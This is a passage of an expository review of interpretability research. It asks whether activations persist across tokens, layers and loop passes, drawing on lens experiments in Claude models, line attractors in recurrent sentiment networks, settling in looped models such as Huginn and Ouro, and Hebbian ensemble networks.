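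Information can also be visible in the workspace without affecting the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the lens coordinates. The model then said the language was French when asked to name it, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passages in fluent Spanish. The lens showed the name of the language about equally often in all of these tasks, so a researcher could not have told from the workspace alone which tasks depended on what it showed. The model must also have represented the language in another form, which the swap did not change and which guided its writing.

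### How long workspace contents last

The paper partly measures persistence across tokens. Gurnee and colleagues counted how often the top word in the lens at one token was also the top word some tokens later, and compared this with shuffled positions. The rate was near chance in early layers, rose sharply about a third of the way through the model, stayed high across the middle layers and fell again near the output. Middle layers therefore carry content that recurs over nearby tokens. But the measure compares only the two ends of an interval, so it counts a word that stays on top throughout the same as one that disappears and returns.

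The researchers also tested lists of 80 words, counting at each comma how many of the words were among the lens's top 25 at any layer in the workspace band. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read appeared, usually the most recent, and only one or two appeared at a single layer. This steady turnover resembles Reser's partial updating, although the model computes the contents separately at each comma. When all the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few items, including words the model had not read yet.

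An early word such as "shark" stays in the lens for dozens of tokens, but the lens also shows animals that have not appeared. The words reflect the category, which each new animal supplies again. When the list changed from one category to another, the old words disappeared within a few items. The list experiment therefore does not separate memory from continuing input. Slow features that follow the topic of a text have the same problem.

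Another experiment does separate them. The model was told to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting, and "orange" ranked first in the lens in the middle of "crookedly". Such target words almost never appeared without an instruction to think of something, so the painting can't have supplied them and attention must have carried them from the instruction. However, a trial counted as successful if the target ranked first at any one layer and token, so the success rate does not show whether the model represented the fruit throughout the sentence or only occasionally.

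Particular contents can change quickly across layers even though the format stays much the same. The lens directions are arranged similarly from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the model. Within that range, Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in steps at the final token. The number 21 reached the top of the lens ranking first, 42 followed about 8 per cent of the model's depth later, and 49 reached the top only in the last layers. This is only one calculation, and none of these measurements shows how long a single concept typically lasts, in layers or in tokens.

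Dehaene and Naccache regard the model's lack of self-sustaining activity as a key difference from the brain, where loops between areas keep a selected representation active. They mention two partial substitutes. Successive layers can carry out a series of steps, as in the calculation above, and each new token lets the model build on what it has already produced. Gurnee and colleagues add that, because of attention, the workspace does not need to maintain its contents, so they may change more abruptly from token to token than human thoughts do.

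At Dehaene and Naccache's suggestion, the Anthropic team tried a test based on conditioning experiments in which an animal has to link two events separated by a delay. The model saw sequences in which the first word determined the last, so that "violin" at the start always meant "river" at the end, with a varying number of other words in between. In preliminary results, suppressing the workspace made the model worse at completing the longer sequences but not those with no gap. The commentary gives no figures. Suppression may have removed the model's representation of "violin" during the words in between, prevented the model from storing it properly, or prevented the model from using it at the end. Longer gaps may also be harder, so that any damage shows up there first.

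### Interventions that leave a gap

If a probe gives the same reading at two tokens, this shows only that similar information can be read at both, assuming the probe's direction still means the same thing. Most of the interventions described so far don't show that a direction's effect can outlast the intervention. The spider swap changed every token, and the emotion experiments kept adding the vector, so they show only that the direction has an effect at some token.

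Gurnee and colleagues came closer with an experiment in which they stopped the intervention before measuring its effect. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the lens direction for one concept, such as "lightning", only to the tokens of the user's message. In most trials, the model named the right concept when it reached the point in its reply where it had to name the thought. The added direction did not make it say "lightning" earlier in the reply.

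They also tested how the information got there by switching off the 1 per cent of attention heads in the workspace layers whose weights were best suited to copying lens directions from one token to another. This lowered the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers did not lower it. The effect was fairly specific, since on ordinary text switching off the selected heads changed the model's top prediction at only 5 per cent of tokens, compared with 2 per cent for the random heads.

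This is causal evidence that a concept can influence a later token after the researchers have stopped adding it, and that attention carries it there. It doesn't show whether "lightning" was present at the tokens in between. To find out, they could remove the "lightning" direction from the beginning of the reply until just before the model names the thought, then restore the normal computation. If the model still named the thought, it would not have needed to represent the concept continuously along that direction.

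## Networks that reuse the same nodes in a loop

Unlike an ordinary transformer, a network with a loop feeds its state back into the same nodes through the same weights. A group of active nodes can therefore help to reactivate itself at the next step, as Hebb proposed. Looping networks provide the most direct test of whether groups persist, because researchers don't have to match features between layers and can disturb the state to see whether it recovers.

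The loop can run from token to token or within a single token. A recurrent network carries its state from each token to the next. A looped language model applies the same layers several times at one token before it predicts the next.

### Fixed points and line attractors

A recurrent network updates its state by a rule of the form

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t)),

where h holds the activations of its N nodes, x is the current input and F is the learned update. A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged when there is no input. To find one, researchers keep the weights as they are and adjust h to minimise

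q = ‖h − F(h, 0)‖² / N.

They repeat the search from many states the network visits while doing its task and accept a result if q is close enough to zero.

Whether the network returns to a fixed point depends on what happens to small disturbances. Close to the point, the update is almost linear, and along certain directions it multiplies a disturbance by a constant factor λ at every step. The disturbance shrinks to 37 per cent of its size after

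τ = 1 / |ln |λ||

steps, which is 1.4 steps for λ = 0.5 and about 1,000 steps for λ = 0.999.

If λ is 1 along one direction and smaller along all the others, the fixed points can form a line. Activity pushed off the line returns to it, but activity pushed along the line stays at its new position. This arrangement, called a line attractor, can store a continuous quantity, whereas a Hopfield network stores separate patterns.

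For example, suppose two nodes update together, and each node's new activation is three quarters of its own last activation plus one quarter of the other's. From (3, 1), the state goes to (2.5, 1.5), then to (2.25, 1.75), and approaches (2, 2). The difference between the nodes halves at every step, while their sum stays at 4. If an input then adds 1 to both nodes, the state moves to (3, 3) and stays there, so the sum works as a running total.

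Networks can learn this mechanism by themselves during training. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained four types of recurrent network to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. In a network trained on Yelp reviews, they found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a curve. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state towards one end and words such as "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words hardly moved it. Disturbances along the slowest direction lasted for about 1,000 tokens, and those along the next two lasted for about 100. The average review had about 175 words, so only a few directions could carry information from the beginning of a review to the end.

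This is persistence in ongoing activity, but it is weaker evidence for ensembles. The activations of single nodes looked uninterpretable, and two or three directions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in the network's states. The network's state kept its position along a direction, but the study did not identify a particular group of nodes that stayed active.

The task also needs little more than a tally of positive and negative words. On film reviews, a simple classifier that ignored word order scored 88.5 per cent, slightly better than any of the four recurrent networks. On Yelp reviews, the best recurrent network scored 95.8 per cent and the simple classifier scored 93.4 per cent. The linear approximation used in the analysis was off by about 10 per cent at each step. When the researchers ran it over whole reviews, these errors built up, and the approximation classified the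 reviews much worse than the real network did.

Later research found variations of this mechanism. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) used an artificial language in which "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" reversed the next four. The trained network had a line attractor for the overall sentiment and separate, quickly fading directions for the effects of these two words. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), networks that sort text into N categories typically have attractors that form a shape with N − 1 dimensions, such as a triangle for three categories. Separate networks therefore tend to reach similar solutions to similar tasks, but this does not show that a single network uses the same nodes for several tasks.

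### How looped language models work

Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, has two ordinary layers at the start, a block of four layers that it applies repeatedly, and two more layers at the end. The number of passes through the block can vary, and researchers often use 16 or 32. Ouro-2.6B instead applies its whole stack of 48 layers four times.

The models also differ in how they use the prompt. Huginn's loop starts from a random state and receives the encoded prompt at every pass. Ouro's loop receives the prompt only at the start, and each later pass receives only the previous pass's output. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) calls the first design a re-read loop and the second a carry loop.

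A model with a single number as its state shows why re-reading helps a loop to settle. Let the update be

s(r+1) = ρ s(r) + e,

where r counts the passes and e is the encoded prompt. If ρ is 0.25 and e is 3, the state approaches 4 from any starting value, and each pass shrinks a disturbance to a quarter of its size. If ρ is 1, the state grows by 3 at every pass and never settles. In the settled case, a different prompt would also give a different fixed point. With e = 6, for instance, the state would move to 8 and lose all trace of the 4.

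### Settling, circling and drifting

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models for 128 passes and measured how far each earlier state was from the last one. The states settled quickly in Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama that other researchers had converted into a loop, but kept drifting in the 1.4-billion-parameter version of Ouro.

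In the settled models, each layer of the repeated block had its own fixed point, so the state changed from layer to layer within a pass but went through nearly the same sequence on the next pass. A researcher would need to compare the same layer across successive passes, rather than adjacent layers, to see that the state had settled.

Some states settle into a repeating orbit instead of a fixed point. Huginn's developers had reported such cases, but Blayney and colleagues found them rare. About 0.02 per cent of Huginn's tokens failed to reach a fixed point without a system prompt, and 0.14 per cent failed with a long prompt describing the model's character. The team chose the detection thresholds by eye, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

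Olszowiec and colleagues examined eight models with a looser test, which counts a token as settled if its last steps are less than a quarter as large as its first. The table combines the two studies.

| Model | Prompt supplied at every pass? | State over 128 passes | Tokens that pass the looser test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | Yes | Settles | 98–100% |
| Parcae | Yes | Settles | 98–100% |
| Looped Llama | Yes | Settles | – |
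| Looped OLMo | Yes | – | 98–100% |
| LoopUS | No | – | 98–100% |
| Ouro-2.6B | No | – | 93–96% |
| Ouro-1.4B | No | Drifts | 10–19% |

The result for Ouro-2.6B doesn't prove that the model reaches a fixed point. A state that kept moving in one direction by steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on would eventually pass the looser test, but it would never settle, because the sum of those steps grows without limit. The researchers also ran Ouro for only six passes. LoopUS has a component that smooths its state, which may explain why it settles without receiving the prompt again.

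The network's top prediction for the next word often stops changing before its state does. In the four Ouro models, Parcae and the looped OLMo, 76 to 89 per cent of answer tokens already had their final top prediction after the first pass. In Huginn, the figure was 33 per cent after one pass and reached 90 per cent after 8 to 11 passes.

Training strongly affects whether a loop settles. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models with five passes and then ran them for 64. Perplexity rose by more than 25 per cent when training adjusted the weights through all five passes, but by at most 2 per cent when it did so through only the last two. They note that researchers disagree about whether looped models should learn fixed points, since some designs use few passes and don't need them. *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes Attractor Models, which repeat a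 module until the state almost stops changing before producing an output.

### Does the settled state matter?

Researchers can test this by withholding the passes that led to the settled state. Normally, each pass over a new token reads the keys and values that earlier tokens produced on the same pass. In the test, it reads only those from their final pass. If the earlier tokens' settled states contain everything that later tokens need, this change should do little harm. Huang and colleagues cite a finding that it barely changed Huginn's accuracy on school mathematics problems but made Ouro's collapse. When they trained their own 1.6-billion-parameter model at a fixed depth, the change cut its accuracy from 50.6 to 21.2 per cent. Models they trained to settle lost at most 0.4 points of their average score over a range of tasks.

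Blayney and colleagues tested the effect of stability by training small versions of Parcae that differed only in ρ, which controls how much of the state carries over. They used at most 16 passes in training and up to 128 afterwards. With ρ = 0.25, the state and the attention patterns stayed steady and predictions did not get worse. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing, the attention patterns drifted, and predictions got worse beyond the depths used in training. The experiment is small, but it comes closer to isolating the effect of stability than a comparison of Huginn with Ouro, because those two models differ in many other ways.

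Neither result shows that a representation sustains itself, since a settled state might last only because the prompt keeps producing it, as in the one-number model.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, tested this in Huginn. They fitted Jacobian lenses for different passes and gave the model the prompt "Fact: The capital city of the country famous for sushi is". "Tokyo" became readable by the second or third pass and stayed readable through the last of the 16 passes. This is a persistent representation by the standard of a probe or lens.

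They then stopped resupplying the prompt from the eighth pass onwards but did not edit the state itself. Until then, the correct answer had a median rank of 11 among the words in the lens across several prompts. Its rank fell to 2,749 within one pass and then to about 40,000, which is no better than chance. Even reducing the supply to a quarter of its strength for only the last four passes changed the next word on all eight prompts.

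A missing input is unlike anything in Huginn's training, so this failure could reflect general damage. In a second experiment, Wang and Reid avoided this problem by replacing the prompt partway through with another ordinary prompt that differed by one word. The output switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when the swap came at the twelfth pass. The old answer faded within about two passes, and the new one was near the top within about four. An answer that could sustain itself should have persisted after the swap. Huginn's "Tokyo" was stable only while the prompt kept regenerating it, unlike a pattern in a Hopfield network, which remains after the cue is gone.

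This also affects how to interpret recovery from noise. Olszowiec and colleagues added random noise to the loop's starting state at the last position of the prompt. Even when the noise was 50 times as large as the state, the re-read models produced broken answers no more often than without it, although their wording changed. All the carry models collapsed when the noise was four times as large as the state. When it was twice as large, Ouro-1.4B still wrote fluently, but the share of unsafe requests it refused fell from 73 to 25 per cent. However, a re-read loop already starts from random noise and receives an intact prompt at every pass, while in a carry loop the added noise corrupts the encoded prompt. The comparison therefore shows that re-reading protects a model, but it does not show that the state of a re-read loop can restore itself.

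### When later passes rebuild or use the state

Ouro handles intermediate results differently from Huginn. Its training rewards good predictions at the end of every loop, and Wang and Reid found that each loop ends in a state close to the words it predicts. The next loop builds up the underlying concepts again. In a question about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, "Italy" was readable in the middle layers of successive loops, but a linear map of the average effect of one loop's state on the next did not carry "Italy" from one loop to the next.

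Interventions supported the same conclusion. Swapping one concept for another in loops 2 to 4 changed the answer as intended in 38 per cent of trials, compared with 21 per cent when the swap was limited to loop 2. In the failures after a loop-2 swap, the new answer typically rose to seventh place and then fell back, while the original returned to first. Wang and Reid attribute this to later loops recomputing the answer from the context, although it looks like an attractor recovering from a disturbance. The repair was limited, since all 42 answers survived the removal of a single concept direction in loop 2, but only six survived the removal of ten.

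A looped network can depend much more on its current state if the task has many successive steps. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained small looped transformers to follow chains of relations, like going from a person to her employer and then to the employer's city. One of their models received the input again at every pass and kept the current item at a fixed position. When the researchers replaced the state at that position with one from another example, the model accurately applied the next relation to the new item, even at steps beyond the longest chains in training.

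This model also re-reads its input, but unlike in Huginn, the input did not override the replaced state. This is probably because Huginn can recompute a simple fact within a few passes, whereas the fourteenth item in a chain depends on the thirteen before it. An error therefore affects the items that follow, and in the runs that Liang and colleagues examined, the model never recovered for long after its first mistake.

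In their other model, which received the input only once and passed intermediate items along the sequence, a representation clearly persisted while its function changed. Soon after the model computed an item, the item's state could support the next step, with a score of 0.650. After further passes, the item was still readable in 96.9 per cent of cases, but the score had fallen to 0.038. Adding a particular direction to the older state raised the score to 0.698, and subtracting it from a fresh state lowered the score to 0.031. Because a probe would detect the same item in both states, it would not show whether the network could use that item.

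Most of these experiments concern directions or whole states. In a settled state, the same nodes have nearly the same activations on every pass, but this doesn't divide those nodes into groups that represent different things.

### Networks designed for ensembles

Some researchers have designed networks in which groups of nodes support one another. *The Cooperative Network Architecture* (Sager, Grewe and colleagues, 2025) describes a network for simple images in which neurons are either active or silent. Fixed filters first detect local features. Neurons in the next stage receive input from these filters and from one another, and a Hebbian rule adjusts the strength of the connections. The neurons that directly support a given neuron form a "net fragment". Fragments that share neurons can join into a "net" that covers a whole object.

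At each step t, the network scales each neuron's total support to between 0 and 1 and raises it to a power that grows with time, normally 1.2 + 0.2t. The neuron is active only if the result exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a neuron with support of 0.6 is active at step 0 (0.54) but silent at step 1 (0.49), while a neuron with support of 0.9 is still active at step 5. When a neuron falls silent, its neighbours lose support, so poorly connected groups disappear.

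Sager and colleagues trained the network only on straight lines, then tested it on bent lines, digits, letters and line drawings. It represented the new shapes by combining fragments it had learned from lines. Its output stayed nearly the same with up to 47.8 per cent noise, and the lines were still distinguishable at 59 per cent. It reliably filled gaps of up to three pixels, and sometimes gaps of six. An autoencoder trained on the same lines failed on the new shapes and tolerated noise only up to about 11.5 per cent, although it was slightly better at filling gaps.

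These experiments demonstrate overlapping groups and pattern completion well. But the image stayed on throughout, so they don't show whether a net would last without its input.

Fragments that share neurons could also interfere with one another. The network reduces this interference by keeping several copies of each feature neuron, with different connections, and allowing only one copy to be active at a time. Two shapes that contain the same line segment can then use different neurons for it. This makes the groups clearer but requires more neurons than full sharing would.

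In *Simulation of neural function in an artificial Hebbian network*, Scott, Hayes and colleagues (2019) studied a network with several regions stacked in levels, where only a limited number of nodes in each region can be active at once. They measured persistence, defined as the Jaccard similarity between a region's active sets at successive steps. The network received three English sentences of about 45 characters each, in random order and one character at a time. After five rounds, persistence in the top region of three reached 0.98.

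Part of this comes from the design, because the upper regions combine several successive inputs before processing them. If a region pools three steps and each step brings an entirely new set of the same size, two successive pooled sets still share two of the four sets they cover between them, a similarity of 0.5. Pooling again at the next level raises the similarity further.

The average similarity of 0.98 also has two possible explanations. If the active set stayed the same within each sentence and changed completely between sentences, the three changes in about 130 steps would give an average of about 0.98. A set that hardly changed at all, even between sentences, could give the same score.

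A second experiment addresses this ambiguity for images. A larger network with 15 regions on four levels watched seven rotating shapes, each for 36 frames. After 200 rounds of training, the set of active nodes in the top region stayed very stable while a shape rotated and generally differed between shapes, so it carried information about the shape. Both this network and the Cooperative Network Architecture show that stable ensembles can be useful, but both were designed to make ensembles persist, so they don't show that ordinary training would produce stable ensembles.

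### Persistence over learning

A group can also persist while the network learns new tasks. Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, trained the controller of a simulated four-legged robot to walk, turn on the spot and hop, in a repeating cycle. They grouped hidden nodes whose activations rose and fell together, then compared the groups before and after each change of behaviour. The largest group scored 16.9 percentage points higher for persistence than the other nodes, and this separation was much weaker in controllers that learned only to walk. Keeping the stable group fixed during new learning did less harm than fixing an equally large group of other nodes, and damaging it did more. The results suggest that one network can reuse a group of nodes across several behaviours, but they don't justify calling that group a "self".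 The study compared the network at different stages of training, so it measured persistence over learning. A group could pass this test even if it were active only briefly during each movement, and later training could break up a group that stays active throughout a task.
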